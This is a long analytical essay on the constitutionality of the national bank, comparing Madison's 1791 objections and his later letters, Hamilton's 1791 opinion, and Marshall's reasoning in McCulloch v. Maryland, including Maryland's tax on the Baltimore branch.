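Madison's rules made the understanding of 1788 a guide to the Constitution's meaning, and he had some good evidence of that understanding. Supporters of the Constitution had defended its lack of a bill of rights by saying that the people kept whatever powers they had not granted. Madison said that if Congress could claim powers by remote implication, nobody could have shown that it had no power to restrict the press. He read to the House from the debates in the Pennsylvania, Virginia and North Carolina conventions, though he did not vouch for the accuracy of the printed versions. He warned that if the bill passed, people would say its supporters had won approval for the Constitution with one set of arguments and were now governing by another.

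Madison's opponents could have said something similar about him. He had written *The Federalist*, a series of essays in favor of the Constitution, with Hamilton and John Jay. In no. 44, published in January 1788, he called it an axiom that "wherever the end is required, the means are authorised." He also explained why the convention had not tried to list the means. A complete list would have needed a digest of laws on every subject in the Constitution and would have had to allow for every future change, because the right means vary with circumstances.

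Taken alone, the axiom seems to permit the bank, but the rest of the sentence limits it to "every particular power necessary for doing" the thing. In the same paragraph Madison says that these powers would have belonged to the government by "unavoidable implication" even if the Constitution had not mentioned them, and he used that phrase again in his speech against the bank. He could therefore accept the axiom and oppose the bank without contradiction, provided "necessary" meant something fairly strict in both places. But the essay's passage on the clause makes no exception for important means. A reader in 1788 would have learned from it that Congress had the means it needed, but not that a means might be too important to be implied.

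Sedgwick raised a different inconsistency in the House. He reminded members that Madison had accepted implied powers before, as in the debate two years earlier over the President's authority to remove officers. Madison could answer that he still accepted some implied powers. The example is harder to reconcile with his rule about importance, since the power to remove officers is an important one.

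Primus makes the most thorough case that Madison's position was new. He cites Madison's failed motion at the convention for a power to grant charters, and a 1785 letter in which Madison doubted that listing a legislature's powers was a good way to limit it. During and after ratification, several states asked for an amendment forbidding Congress to charter companies, or at least companies with monopolies. Madison left this out of the amendments he proposed in 1789, and Congress voted it down when other members proposed it. The first sign Primus finds that Madison was considering a challenge to Congress's power to charter the bank is a letter of 30 January 1791, three days before the speech. In the speech, Madison called the limited list of powers the "essential characteristic" of the government.

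Primus suggests that Madison had real constitutional concerns about the bank but could not find a clause that prohibited it, so he recast them as an argument about the Constitution's list of congressional powers. Primus admits that this is an inference. He also thinks the members who called Madison's argument a ruse were too dismissive, because Madison may have changed his mind in good faith and an argument can be sound even if its author thought of it late.

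The evidence weakens Madison's appeal to history more than his reasoning about means. If he had not treated the list as an important limit in 1787, it is harder to believe that everyone else had. The proposed amendments also weaken that appeal, because a state that was sure Congress could not charter companies had less reason to ask for a ban. They are not conclusive, since people also asked for amendments just to be safe. But the chain argument and his objection to a long charter do not depend on what Madison believed in 1787.

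### The letter to Roane

In 1819, after the Supreme Court upheld the second bank in *McCulloch v. Maryland*, the Virginia judge Spencer Roane sent Madison his written criticisms of the decision. Madison replied in *Letter from James Madison to Spencer Roane (1819)* that the Court had replaced "a definite connection between means and ends" with a discretion that had no practical limit. He criticized the Court's general doctrine and did not mention the bank's charter, which he had signed. He thought the judges should have decided the case in front of them and let the meaning of the Constitution emerge from a series of cases.

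The letter restates the chain argument in a more general form. Because everything in an economy affects everything else, at least remotely, a power over one thing can become a power over all the others unless "some obvious and precise affinity" limits it. Madison added that a legislature can exchange its ends and means whenever it likes. Before the Revolution, Parliament had described its taxes on American commerce either as a way to regulate trade or as trade regulation meant to raise revenue, whichever suited it at the time.

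The Court had said it would strike down a law if Congress used its powers as a pretext for pursuing an end the Constitution had not given it. Madison thought this protection too weak, and used a tobacco monopoly to explain why. The old French government was said to have granted such monopolies so that a few people would become rich enough to lend to it. The Court could strike down a monopoly that Congress granted merely to enrich its holders. But Madison believed the Court's own doctrine would prevent it from interfering if Congress granted the same monopoly as a means of borrowing money, even though the law and its effect on tobacco growers would be the same.

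He also gave a better reason than he had in 1791 for not inferring important powers. In a country with one government, a useful power must belong to that government or nobody can exercise it, so its importance is a reason to think the government has it. In the United States, a power that the Constitution did not give to Congress might still belong to the states, and the people might have preferred to leave it there. If experience showed that Congress needed more power, they could amend the Constitution. This reasoning works best for powers that a state can use, but Ames had argued in 1791 that no state could establish a national bank.

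Madison wanted a "reasonable medium" between reading the Constitution as strictly as a criminal law and reading it so loosely that its character changed, but he did not say exactly where that was. Calabresi and his co-authors suggest a modern equivalent in the "congruence and proportionality" test that the Supreme Court has applied to laws enforcing the Fourteenth Amendment. The Court has used it to strike down several laws, so judges can evidently work with a standard between indispensable and merely useful. When two of the three applied the test to leading cases on federal power, they found only a few that might have come out differently. They changed only the meaning of "necessary" and kept the rest of the doctrine, so their result does not show what would happen if courts also adopted Madison's rule about important powers.

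## Hamilton's test of an obvious relation to a listed end

Before turning to the word "necessary," Hamilton argued in *Opinion on the Constitutionality of the Bank* that when a constitution gives a government a power, it also gives it the means of using that power. He therefore did not need to find a power to create corporations on the Constitution's list.

Hamilton had made part of this argument three years earlier in *Federalist, no. 33*, published on 2 January 1788. He defined a power as the ability to do a thing, and that ability as the power to employ the means necessary to do it. By this definition, a power to collect taxes includes the power to pass the laws needed to collect them. He concluded that the Constitution would work exactly the same way without the Necessary and Proper Clause, which the convention had probably added as a precaution against quibbling. Madison also thought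 the clause gave Congress nothing new, and Randolph told Washington that both sides should treat it as "surplusage," according to the notes in Founders Online. All three men believed that the grants themselves carried implied powers, but they disagreed about how much each grant implied.

### The argument in steps

The core of Hamilton's opinion can be set out as follows:

1. Every power vested in a government includes a right to use all means "requisite, and fairly applicable" to the ends of that power, within three limits.
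2. The federal government is sovereign over the objects of its listed powers, though not over anything else.
3. Congress may therefore use any means fairly applicable to those objects, within the same limits.
4. Creating corporations is one of the means that sovereign governments have.
5. A national bank is fairly applicable to several of the listed powers, and none of the limits rules it out.
6. Congress may therefore incorporate a national bank.

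The three limits exclude any means that the Constitution specifically restricts, any that is immoral, and any that is contrary to "the essential ends of political society." Hamilton did not explain who would decide whether a means was immoral. When he later restated his position as a test, he included only the constitutional limit. He may have thought the other two too obvious to repeat, but the later passage alone gives a weaker rule than his original one.

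Hamilton agreed with Jefferson that Congress has only the powers that the people delegated to it, which he thought was true of every government. But he argued that implied powers are delegated as fully as express ones, so the Tenth Amendment can't show how much power Congress received. Readers have to work that out from the Constitution's particular provisions.

Hamilton also described a third class, "resulting powers," which follow from the whole body of a government's powers and the nature of political society. If the United States conquered a neighbor's territory, he wrote, it would surely govern that territory and could pass any kind of law there, including a charter. He used this example to show that Congress must be able to create corporations somewhere. His case for the bank is stronger because it does not depend on resulting powers, since a power derived from the government's powers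 as a whole is hard to check against a list.

Kaczorowski (2016), in *Inherent National Sovereignty Constitutionalism*, a legal history of the two national banks, reads the opinion as stating a wider theory that Congress has the powers of any sovereign legislature but may use them only for the ends the Constitution assigns. That fits the steps above. Kaczorowski adds that supporters of the theory also took ends from the Preamble, such as justice, defense and the general welfare. Hamilton's test is narrower, because he required the end to fall within one of the specified powers.

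### Policing Philadelphia and policing the capital

Hamilton illustrated the limits of his principle with an example from Philadelphia, where Congress was meeting. Congress could not create a corporation to superintend the city's "police", which then meant the general good order of a town, because it had no authority over that subject. It could create one to help collect taxes, or for trade with foreign countries, between the states or with the Indian tribes. The cases would differ only in their ends, since each would use the same legal instrument.

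Hamilton returned to policing later in the opinion, which Founders Online prints in full. The Constitution gives Congress exclusive authority to legislate for the future seat of government. He argued that Congress could therefore charter a corporation to police the new capital on the Potomac, even though a corporation with the same duties in Philadelphia would be unlawful. Congress had already created governments for the territories northwest and south of the Ohio River. Hamilton regarded a government as a corporation of the highest kind, and Randolph had admitted that Congress could institute a government in the western territory.

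These examples disprove the claim that Congress can never create a corporation. They support the bank less strongly, because they come from unusually broad grants of power. A power to pass every kind of law for a place obviously includes a power to grant charters there. Hamilton still had to show that a charter could also serve a narrower power, such as the power to borrow.

### Why necessity is a test of wisdom

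In his reply to Jefferson, Hamilton argued that how necessary a measure is can be a test only of its "expediency," meaning whether it is wise. In his view, the legal right to adopt it depended on the relation between the measure and the end.

Hamilton applied this test even to measures he disliked. *Alexander Hamilton on Banks*, a set of extracts from the end of his opinion, includes the case of a government that sells the income from a tax for a fixed sum and leaves the buyers to collect it. He wrote that Congress could incorporate the buyers, though only very extraordinary circumstances would persuade him that it should. He shared the common doubts about the usefulness of trading companies, but had no doubt that Congress could charter one to open a new branch of foreign trade. In his view, whether the bank would do any good was no more a constitutional question than whether to sell western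 land for twenty or thirty cents an acre.

This distinction has some merit. A well-run bank and a badly run one have the same relation to borrowing, and a lawyer can see that relation without forecasting the bank's profits. But the relation between a means and an end also comes in degrees, and Hamilton himself described the bank's relation to various powers as "more or less direct." His test therefore still requires judging how closely a measure relates to its end, though not how badly the government needs it. He accepted that some cases would be clearly inside federal power, some clearly outside it, and others open to reasonable disagreement.

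### The criterion and the further criterion

Under Hamilton's test, a measure "may safely be deemed" to be within national authority if its end is clearly within one of the specified powers, it has an obvious relation to that end, and no particular provision of the Constitution forbids it.

Hamilton immediately added that it also matters whether the measure abridges a pre-existing right of any state or individual. If it does not, he argued, there is a strong presumption that the measure is constitutional, and a slighter relation to a listed end may be enough.

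Hamilton did not say what happens if the measure does abridge a right. The natural reading is that the presumption disappears and the relation has to be closer. He can't have meant that every such measure is void, because he also wrote that Congress could use its power over trade to forbid people to export goods, although the common law of every state allowed it.

One of Hamilton's earlier examples shows why the further criterion matters. In *Federalist* no. 33, he imagined Congress abolishing a state's land tax on the pretext that it interfered with federal revenue, and called this an evident invasion of the state's authority. Yet the measure seems to pass all three parts of the 1791 criterion, because raising revenue is a listed end, removing a competing tax has an obvious relation to it, and no particular provision forbids it. Hamilton could object that the measure takes away a state's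 existing right to tax, but he would then have to give that right more weight than his brief statement of the further criterion does.

The same essay gave changing a state's law of descent, its rules of inheritance, as another example of overreach. This could have embarrassed Hamilton in 1791, when Jefferson complained that the bank bill would do just that. Hamilton answered that a corporation has no heirs, so the law of descent does not apply to it and remains unchanged. That is a fair answer about inheritance within families, but it also suggests that Congress could easily get around a state law by leaving it alone and creating owners it does not cover.

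Hamilton thought the bank easily met the further criterion because it left others free to go into banking, as the Bank of New York had done without a charter. He was right about banking but less clearly so about land, since the states would lose some control over who could hold it.

Near the end of the opinion, as printed in Founders Online, Hamilton suggested another guide: whether an institution's uses relate more directly to the powers given to the federal government or to those left to the states. He admitted that this was less precise, but it answers some of Madison's examples better than the main criterion does. A chartered monopoly over manufacturing might well help the government borrow, but most of what it did would concern matters left to the states. Hamilton thought the bank related more directly to federal powers, and that its value for the common defense was decisive.

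### From the bank to the listed powers

In the Founders Online text, Hamilton begins applying his test by narrowing what he had to justify. People could already pool their money and lend it, and the government could buy shares in their business and accept its notes for taxes, so only the act of incorporation needed a basis in the listed powers. He claimed that a bank had an immediate relation to taxing and borrowing, and a more or less direct one to trade between the states and to supporting armies and fleets.

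Hamilton connected the bank to tax collection in stages. Congress has to decide what people may pay their taxes in. It had chosen gold and silver, but it could have chosen goods, the notes of existing banks, or government bills. If it issued bills, it could set aside coin to redeem them, and such a fund is already a simple bank. The officers in charge might then accept private deposits and lend at interest. Congress might also vest the fund in those officers and their successors, so that a later government could not easily seize it. That would make them a corporation, because they could hold property in succession as a legal person. Hamilton then supposed that the public did not trust a bank run entirely by officials, that the states had no banks, and that a shortage of coin was reducing tax receipts. In that case, chartering a bank like the one in the bill would plainly be a way to collect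 taxes.

This differs from the chain Madison had warned about, in which each means became the end for the next. Hamilton kept tax collection as the end throughout and changed the institution. The early stages are persuasive because everything in them helps people pay their taxes. Private deposits and loans have much less to do with taxes, and he offered little argument for adding them except that denying Congress these additions would "refine away all government." The bank would still be directly linked to taxes by supplying convenient money for paying them. He also claimed an indirect link, since more money in circulation would make taxes easier to pay. Both links are real, but neither explains most of what a bank does.

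The power to borrow was a stronger basis for the bank, and Hamilton had a current example. On 27 January Washington had told Congress about new attacks on the northwestern frontier, and Congress was preparing to raise another regiment. A tax on spirits was to pay for it, but officials would not begin to collect the tax until July. The preparations had to start at once, so the government had to borrow, and Hamilton asked who could lend to it if there were no banks.

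He then imagined that there were none, and that a group of lenders offered the money on condition that Congress incorporate them. Borrowers often give lenders something besides interest. Britain had given them lottery tickets, and American loan contracts in Holland exempted the debt from taxes and from seizure in wartime. Hamilton saw no reason a government could not offer a charter in the same way.

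The example shows that a charter can be a condition of a loan, but not what else can be. The lenders might ask for a monopoly of the tobacco trade, the case Madison later put to Roane, and that would have just as obvious a relation to the loan. Because the monopoly would also take away other people's right to trade, it would lose the presumption in its favor under the further criterion. Hamilton does not say in his opinion whether it would then fail.

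Randolph had objected that borrowing presupposes a fund already accumulated. Hamilton replied that lenders often do not have the whole sum beforehand, and that the operation itself can put their resources to work. He also attacked Randolph's method of listing what each power included and noting that corporations were absent. Randolph's list for borrowing covered the sum, the interest and the repayment, but left out the security for the loan. His list for foreign commerce left out everything about American ships and sailors, on which Congress had already legislated. Under taxation, Randolph had included the "mode of collection," which could cover almost any administrative arrangement, including a bank. Hamilton was right that an incomplete list of the means a power includes can't prove that the power excludes a particular means, a difficulty Madison had recognized in *Federalist* no. 44.

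The links to trade and defense are weaker. Hamilton argued that notes accepted in every state would give merchants a convenient means of exchange and save them from sending coin back and forth. To treat this as regulating trade, he had to define regulation as general arrangements for the benefit of commerce, which would include almost anything that makes business easier. His defense argument mainly repeated the borrowing argument, since the bank would help the army by lending the government money to pay for it.

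Hamilton also relied on the clause that lets Congress make needful rules about federal property. The government would own part of the bank's stock, and he thought tax money was property too. Randolph had excluded tax money because the government raises it to dispose of it. Hamilton answered that the government raises money to pay troops and creditors, and that disposing of it is only a step toward those ends. That is a good answer to Randolph, but Hamilton's argument is too broad, because if part ownership is enough, Congress could bring nearly any business under the clause by buying some of its shares.

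Finally, Hamilton thought that the powers to tax, borrow, coin money and manage federal property, taken together, showed a design to give Congress everything it needed to run the nation's finances. Other countries commonly used banks for this, so he wanted something close to an explicit prohibition before he would conclude that Congress could not. Madison had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same detailed list. They disagreed partly about the burden of proof, since Madison wanted Congress to hold back when in doubt and Hamilton thought that "nothing but demonstration" should exclude the power.

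### Whether a partial grant carries a sovereign's means

The weakest part of Hamilton's argument is the premise that a government with limited powers is sovereign within them and can therefore choose its means as any sovereign can. According to Kaczorowski, Madison had already complained in the House that the bank's supporters inferred powers from the general nature of government.

Randolph made a related objection about interpretation, quoted in the notes in Founders Online. He thought that a constitution, as a summary, deserved a more liberal reading than an ordinary law, but he wanted the federal Constitution read more strictly than a state's because there was "greater danger of Error in defining partial than general powers." He does not explain the danger in that passage, but one is easy to see. Reading a power of Congress too broadly gives Congress authority that belonged to someone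 else, whereas a state legislature probably had the authority anyway when one of its powers is read too broadly.

Hamilton answered that lawyers read a government's powers liberally because public needs are so varied, and that the national government faces more of these needs, and more critical ones, than the states do. He wrote that the danger of error might be "a prudential reason for caution in practice," but could not be a rule of interpretation. The variety and urgency of national needs are a good reason to want Congress to have a wide choice of means, especially in war and finance, but they are weaker evidence that the Constitution gave it that choice. Hamilton's argument also leaves the caution largely to Congress, the body whose authority is in doubt. In *Federalist* no. 33 he had written that the national government must be the first judge of whether it is using its powers properly,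 and the people the last.

Hamilton had two other arguments for the premise. One was that the Constitution also forbids the states to do many important things, so if limits destroyed sovereignty, no American government would be sovereign. This shows that a government can have full authority over part of a field. But Congress has to connect each law to a listed end, and a state legislature does not, because it keeps every power that nobody has taken from it. The more freely Congress can choose its means, the more subjects it can reach from the same list.

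Hamilton's other argument relied on the clause that makes federal law the supreme law of the land. He reasoned that a government able to make supreme law on a subject must be sovereign over it. But the clause covers only laws made in pursuance of the Constitution. Hamilton had stressed this himself in 1788, when he wrote that acts beyond Congress's powers would be mere usurpation. The clause therefore makes federal laws within those powers prevail over conflicting state laws, without defining how far the powers go.

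The comparison with a farm manager shows what "sovereign" adds. An owner can give a manager complete authority over the crops, and the manager may then choose the seed and hire workers without asking. But that authority does not necessarily let the manager do everything the owner could do to improve the harvest, such as mortgaging the farm to buy more seed. Hamilton might have said that a mortgage was not "fairly applicable" to growing crops, but then the limit comes from those two words, which he did not define.

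Hamilton could have defended the bank on the narrower premise that a grant of power includes the means governments usually use to exercise it. Banks met that standard, by his own evidence from other commercial nations. This premise would have brought him close to Randolph's "natural means," and he would not have needed to call Congress sovereign. But it would have justified fewer measures, because it would have excluded new or unusual ones that had an obvious relation to a listed end.

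## Marshall's opinion in McCulloch v. Maryland

Washington signed the bank bill in 1791, but the Supreme Court did not rule on Congress's power to charter a bank until 1819. By then the first bank had closed, Madison had approved a second one, and Maryland was trying to tax it.

### How Madison came to sign a bank charter

Gallatin recommended renewing the first bank's charter in March 1809, but Congress did not debate it properly until January 1811, two months before the charter ran out. The House voted against renewal by one vote, according to Federal Reserve History. In February the Senate divided 17 to 17, by the ABA Banking Journal's count, and Vice President George Clinton broke the tie against the bank. Madison, by then President, wanted the charter renewed, according to the Miller Center's *George Clinton (1809-1812)*, but Clinton objected on constitutional grounds. Constitutional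 Law Reporter quotes him as saying that government "is not to be strengthened by an assumption of doubtful powers."

War with Britain began the following year. Hill's *The Second Bank of the United States* recounts that the British blockade cut off much of the tariff revenue on which the government depended, and that by 1815 the government was heavily in debt. Congress passed a bill for a new bank in January 1815, and Madison vetoed it. His *Veto Message on the National Bank* set aside the constitutional question because all three branches had repeatedly recognized such a bank as valid and the nation seemed to agree. He objected instead that the bank would enjoy a twenty-year monopoly of the profits of national banking without any legal duty to help the Treasury through the war.

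Madison signed a different bill on 10 April 1816. The act, which Ruhr University Bochum reprints as *Charter der Second Bank of the United States, 1816*, gave the bank a capital of $35 million and a term ending on 3 March 1836. The federal government again held a fifth of the capital, and the President would appoint five of the 25 directors. The bank had to pay the government $1.5 million for its privileges and, according to the text in FRASER, move public money around the country free of charge.

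Madison explained his change of position in *Mr. Madison to Mr. Ingersoll*, a letter of June 1831, without retracting what he had said in 1791. He thought that legislators and Presidents should treat a settled reading of the Constitution as judges treat a long line of decisions, which they follow even when they privately disagree. His reasons were that people need to know what the law is, and that a public that leaves a repeated interpretation alone has in effect approved it. Congress had debated the first bank fully, recognized it every year for twenty years and once extended it into a new state, and neither local authorities nor the public had resisted.

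Clinton's vote is awkward for this argument because it defeated the bank on the constitutional question, which Madison thought settled. Madison replied that some senators had accepted the power but disliked the plan, and that on the constitutional question alone the bank had a decided majority. He was well placed to know, but he was writing twenty years later, in a letter in which he misdated his own signature to 1817. Even if he was right about the Senate, his position was uncomfortable, because as President he felt bound by a precedent that he had warned the House in 1791 would be dangerous.

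### The tax and the lawsuit

The bank opened a branch in Baltimore in 1817. On 11 February 1818 Maryland's legislature taxed every bank operating in the state without its permission, and the Baltimore branch was apparently the only one. Such a bank could issue notes only on stamped paper bought from the state. The stamp cost ten cents for a five-dollar note and rose in steps to twenty dollars for a thousand-dollar note, so the tax was between 1 and 2 percent of a note's face value. A bank could avoid the stamps by paying $15,000 a year in advance, which was cheaper if it issued more than $750,000 a year in five-dollar notes. Any officer who broke the law forfeited $500 for each offense, and half of every penalty went to the informer.

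James McCulloch, the branch's cashier, issued unstamped notes to George Williams. An informer, John James, sued McCulloch on behalf of himself and the state. The two sides agreed on the facts and agreed that McCulloch would owe $2,500 and costs if the tax was valid, so the courts had to decide only the constitutional question. According to the report of *McCulloch v. Maryland*, he lost in the Baltimore County Court and again in the state's highest court. The U.S. Supreme Court heard the case in February and March 1819 and decided it on 6 March.

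Chief Justice John Marshall wrote for a unanimous Court in *McCulloch v. Maryland*. He considered whether Congress could incorporate a bank and, if it could, whether Maryland could tax the bank's branch there.

### What practice could prove

Marshall began with history, saying that whether Congress could charter a bank was hardly an open question. The first Congress had understood the constitutional objection, heard it argued with great ability and passed the bank bill anyway. A later Congress had let the charter expire, but a short experience without a bank had changed the minds of even those most prejudiced against it.

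Marshall wrote that people could still resist a "bold and daring usurpation" even if they had accepted it for longer than they had accepted the bank. But the bank raised a doubtful question, which concerned how the people's representatives divided power among themselves and did not touch the great principles of liberty. On such a question, he thought the government's practice should carry considerable weight, especially after investors had risked an immense amount of property in reliance on it.

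Madison had given practice more weight, since he thought it could override a President's own reading of the Constitution. Marshall thought the bank would be lawful even if the question were new. He was wise not to rest the case on practice, because most of it was Congress's own, and an agent does not acquire authority to do something merely by doing it often. If an owner watches for twenty years without objecting, that is some evidence that the owner allowed it, but at least some of the people's representatives had objected in 1811.

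### Whose government it was

Maryland's lawyers argued that because the states had delegated the federal government its powers, Congress had to exercise them in subordination to the states. Marshall answered that the Philadelphia convention's draft was only a proposal until the people approved it, through conventions they had elected for the purpose. These conventions met state by state, but Marshall asked where else the people should have met. He added that the state legislatures could not reject what the conventions decided.

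In principal-agent terms, Maryland claimed to be one of the principals, and Marshall replied that the principal was the people of the whole country. His reply matters a great deal to whether one state may interfere with the bank, but less to whether Congress could create it, because the people can grant narrow powers as easily as broad ones. Marshall seems to have seen this, since he introduced the conclusion with the words "whatever may be the influence of this fact on the case." He also accepted that the federal government had only its enumerated powers, and added that it was supreme within them.

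### Great outlines and a choice of means

Marshall next explained why a power might exist without appearing on the list. He pointed first to the missing word "expressly" and then to the nature of the document. He argued that a constitution that named every means of using every power would be as long as a legal code, and the public would probably never understand it. So a constitution marks only the "great outlines" of a government and its important objects, and readers deduce the "minor ingredients" from those objects. In this context he wrote that "we must never forget, that it is a constitution we are expounding."

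Madison had made much the same argument in *The Federalist*. It is a strong argument for having implied powers at all, but it does not show that a bank is a minor ingredient. Marshall admitted that a grant of great powers does not include other powers merely because they are less important, so he needed a further argument.

Marshall derived Congress's implied powers from the government's duties. Congress has to collect revenue and support armies across a country that stretched from the St. Croix to the Gulf of Mexico, and it may have to move money raised in one region to another. Marshall reasoned that a government with the right and the duty to do something must have a choice of means, and that anyone who claims one suitable means is off limits has to prove the exception. Maryland's lawyers conceded that a power to raise revenue implied a power to carry the money from place to place by the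 usual means, and denied only that Congress could create a corporation to do it.

The argument from duty is stronger for some powers than for others. Congress can hardly decline to pay its soldiers, but it has no duty to borrow, so it fails no one by choosing not to. Marshall's other reason covers both kinds of power. The nation gave these powers for its own benefit, so it presumably did not want to make them "difficult, hazardous and expensive" to use, as he wrote in the Supreme Court's full opinion.

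Maryland argued that implied powers did not include creating corporations, because creating one is an act of sovereignty. Marshall replied that every law is an act of sovereignty, so this objection would rule out all implied legislation. He also denied that incorporation was one of the great powers that Congress could hold only by express grant, since nobody creates a corporation for its own sake. Donors incorporate a charity to administer their gifts, and a city incorporates to govern itself well.

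### The clause as a grant

Marshall turned to the Necessary and Proper Clause only after concluding that Congress could choose its means, and he wanted to show that the clause did not take that choice away. Maryland's lawyers argued that it did, by limiting Congress to means that were strictly necessary. They said the framers had included the clause among Congress's powers to let it make laws. Marshall doubted that any member of the convention thought a legislature needed permission to legislate, since the Constitution had already created one and described how a bill becomes law.

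Marshall argued at length that "necessary" often means only useful or convenient. The Supreme Court's other reasons concerned the form of the Necessary and Proper Clause. The framers put it among the powers of Congress, not among the limits in the next section of the Constitution, and worded it as an additional power. If they had wanted a limit, they could have written that Congress shall pass no laws except necessary and proper ones. The Court also saw no motive for them to disguise a limit as a grant of power. Opponents of the Constitution feared that the new government would be too strong, so the framers would have had more reason to disguise a grant of power than a limit on it.

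Marshall's point about motive is good, but his point about placement proves less, because a grant can be narrow. An owner who authorizes a manager to make "all necessary repairs" has given a power, but the manager still may not build a new barn. Marshall could answer that Congress already had its choice of means without the clause, so a narrow grant would do no harm. But that answer depends entirely on his argument from the nature of the government. He concluded that if the clause did not enlarge Congress's powers, it did not restrain them either, and that the framers had probably included it to remove doubts.

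### The conditions of the test

Marshall summed up the first half of his opinion in one sentence, which lawyers now treat as the McCulloch test. The end must be legitimate and "within the scope of the constitution." The means must be appropriate, "plainly adapted to that end," not prohibited, and consistent with "the letter and spirit of the constitution." He did not define each condition separately, and some overlap.

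A legitimate end is presumably one that a government may properly pursue. Raising money to pay an army is legitimate, but raising it to enrich the legislators who voted for the tax is not, whatever powers their constitution gives them.

An end can be legitimate and still lie outside the Constitution's scope. Education is an example, since Congress has no listed power over it. Under Marshall's test, Congress could not incorporate a school in Baltimore simply to educate the city's children, but it could found an academy to train naval officers, because maintaining a navy is a listed power.

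"Appropriate" is the vaguest of the conditions. It clearly does not mean indispensable. The Constitution requires officials to swear to support it, and the Supreme Court thought it would be insane to deny that Congress could add another oath of office, even though the departments could run without one. It is harder to say what the word excludes. If Congress confiscated the whole farm of anyone who paid a small tax one day late, people would probably pay on time, but most readers would call the penalty inappropriate because it is so disproportionate. Marshall did not say whether the condition rules out means that are this disproportionate.

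A means is plainly adapted to an end when it helps achieve that end and the connection is easy to see. Marshall's discussion of the mail supplies an example. Congress has a listed power to establish post offices and post roads. From this it had inferred a power to carry the mail, and from that a power to punish people who rob it. Madison distrusted such chains of inference, but punishing mail robbers obviously helps the post. Subsidizing reading lessons, on the theory that people would then send more letters, might also help, but few people would call it plainly adapted to running a postal service.

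The condition that a means not be prohibited is the easiest to apply. For example, the Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports from any state. A tax on exported tobacco would be an effective means of raising revenue, which is a listed end, but it would still be void.

Marshall also required that a measure be consistent with the letter and spirit of the Constitution. The letter adds little to his requirement that the measure not be prohibited, but the spirit could rule out a measure that violates no particular clause yet conflicts with the way the Constitution divides power. Hamilton's criterion had appeared to let Congress abolish a state's land tax. Marshall's test could prevent that if a court held that the Constitution assumes the states will continue to support themselves. He did not apply the spirit requirement to any act of Congress, so its reach is uncertain.

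Marshall spent little time showing that the bank itself passed the test. He called it a convenient, useful and essential instrument for the government's "fiscal operations" and said this was no longer controversial. According to him, everyone who had managed the nation's finances agreed, and leading statesmen had given up their earlier objections. He was just as brief about the branches. Congress had let the directors open branches wherever they saw fit, and Marshall thought Congress could safely trust them with that choice as long as the government could require a branch where it needed one. So Congress could use an implied power to create the bank and then leave some of the choices about means to the bank.

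### Pretext and the degree of necessity

Marshall set two limits on how Congress could use this freedom and one on how judges could respond. The Court would have the "painful duty" of striking down any measure that the Constitution prohibited, and any law that Congress passed "under the pretext of executing its powers" to achieve something the Constitution had not entrusted to it. Suppose that Congress chartered a company to collect revenue, but gave it none to collect and let it run Maryland's schools. Revenue collection would be a pretext for running schools, which the Constitution does not entrust to Congress.

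However, if a law was not prohibited and really did help to achieve an end listed in the Constitution, the Court would not ask how badly the government needed it. Marshall wrote that to inquire into "the degree of its necessity" would be "to tread on legislative ground." On this view, a bank that saved the Treasury $1,000 a year would be as constitutional as one that saved $100,000, though voters might reasonably complain about the first.

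This also disposed of Jefferson's argument that the state banks could do the work. Marshall thought their existence irrelevant. Nothing in the Constitution indicated that the federal government was to depend on the states for its means, and a government that relied on banks it did not control could lose their services when it needed them most. Even if the state banks were adequate, Congress had the right to choose between them and a national bank.

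### What Marshall took from Hamilton

*Misreading McCulloch v. Maryland* (Schwartz, 2015) quotes the historian Charles Hobson, who could trace nearly everything in the first half of Marshall's opinion to Hamilton's paper or to other earlier arguments. Marshall's points about the choice of means, sovereignty and corporations all follow Hamilton, and his phrase "plainly adapted" is very close to Hamilton's "obvious relation."

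Hamilton had also treated the degree of necessity as a question of wisdom, and Marshall added the rule that Congress, not the courts, decides it. Hamilton was advising a President, who could veto a bill because he thought it unwise. A court cannot strike down a law on that ground, so Marshall had more reason than Hamilton to avoid judging the degree of necessity.

Marshall differed from Hamilton in other ways. He added the spirit of the Constitution as a limit and left out Hamilton's further criterion about existing rights. Hamilton had relied mainly on the people to correct a Congress that exceeded its powers, whereas Marshall promised that the Court would act against prohibited measures and pretexts. Marshall also accepted, as Madison had, that some powers are too great for Congress to hold merely as a means of exercising other powers.

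Marshall was also more guarded than Hamilton about what the listed powers covered. Hamilton had tried to connect the bank to taxing, borrowing, trade and defense in turn, while Marshall named these powers and then spoke of fiscal operations in general. Schwartz argues that this was deliberate. Supporters of the bank had offered the Court broad readings of the power over commerce and of federal control of the money supply, and Marshall avoided both. Schwartz also notes that all five presidential administrations had accepted the bank by 1819, so upholding it was not especially bold. He is persuasive about what Marshall left out, but a judge can decline to say how far the commerce power extends and still give Congress great freedom in choosing the means of exercising it.

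### Creating and preserving

The second question was whether Maryland could tax the branch, and the state had a respectable case. The states had kept their power to tax, with a few exceptions such as duties on imports and exports, none of which mentioned a federal bank. Maryland's lawyers argued that the state could use this acknowledged power on the bank, and that the Constitution relied on the states not to abuse it. They did not claim that a state could defy an act of Congress.

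Marshall conceded that no express provision covered the case. He reasoned from the principle that the Constitution and the laws made under it are supreme over the constitutions and laws of the states, and drew three corollaries from it:

1. "A power to create implies a power to preserve."
2. A power to destroy, if "wielded by a different hand," is incompatible with the powers to create and to preserve.
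3. Where powers conflict in this way, the supreme authority prevails.

Marshall reasoned that Congress's power to create the bank implied the power to preserve it. A tax can be heavy enough to close a bank, so if Maryland could tax this one, it could undo what Congress had lawfully done. Because federal law is supreme, Maryland could not impose the tax.

Maryland's tax was far too light to destroy the bank. The flat payment of $15,000 was less than 0.05 percent of the bank's capital. Marshall refused to consider the rate because he thought judges should not decide how much tax was too much. There is some reason to look beyond the single tax, since the bank eventually had 25 branches, according to Hill, and the same charge on each would have come to $375,000 a year, or about 1.1 percent of its capital. But a court could have struck down destructive taxes and left modest ones alone, and Marshall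 gave up that option for the sake of a clear rule.

Marshall's better argument does not depend on the tax rate. Constituents can vote out a legislature that taxes them too heavily, and the Supreme Court regarded this as the only real security against abuse. But Maryland's tax on the national bank fell on an institution that belonged to the people of all the states, most of whom had no vote in Maryland. Marshall said that the people of one state would not trust those of another with power over even the most insignificant operations of their own state government. If Maryland could tax the bank, it could also tax the mail, the mint, patents and the papers of the federal courts.

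Maryland's lawyers had argued that the two governments should be treated equally, so if Congress could tax state banks, a state could tax the national bank. Marshall's point about voters answers this argument. Maryland's people have a say when Congress taxes a Maryland bank because they elect members of Congress, but the people of Ohio have no say when Maryland taxes the national bank.

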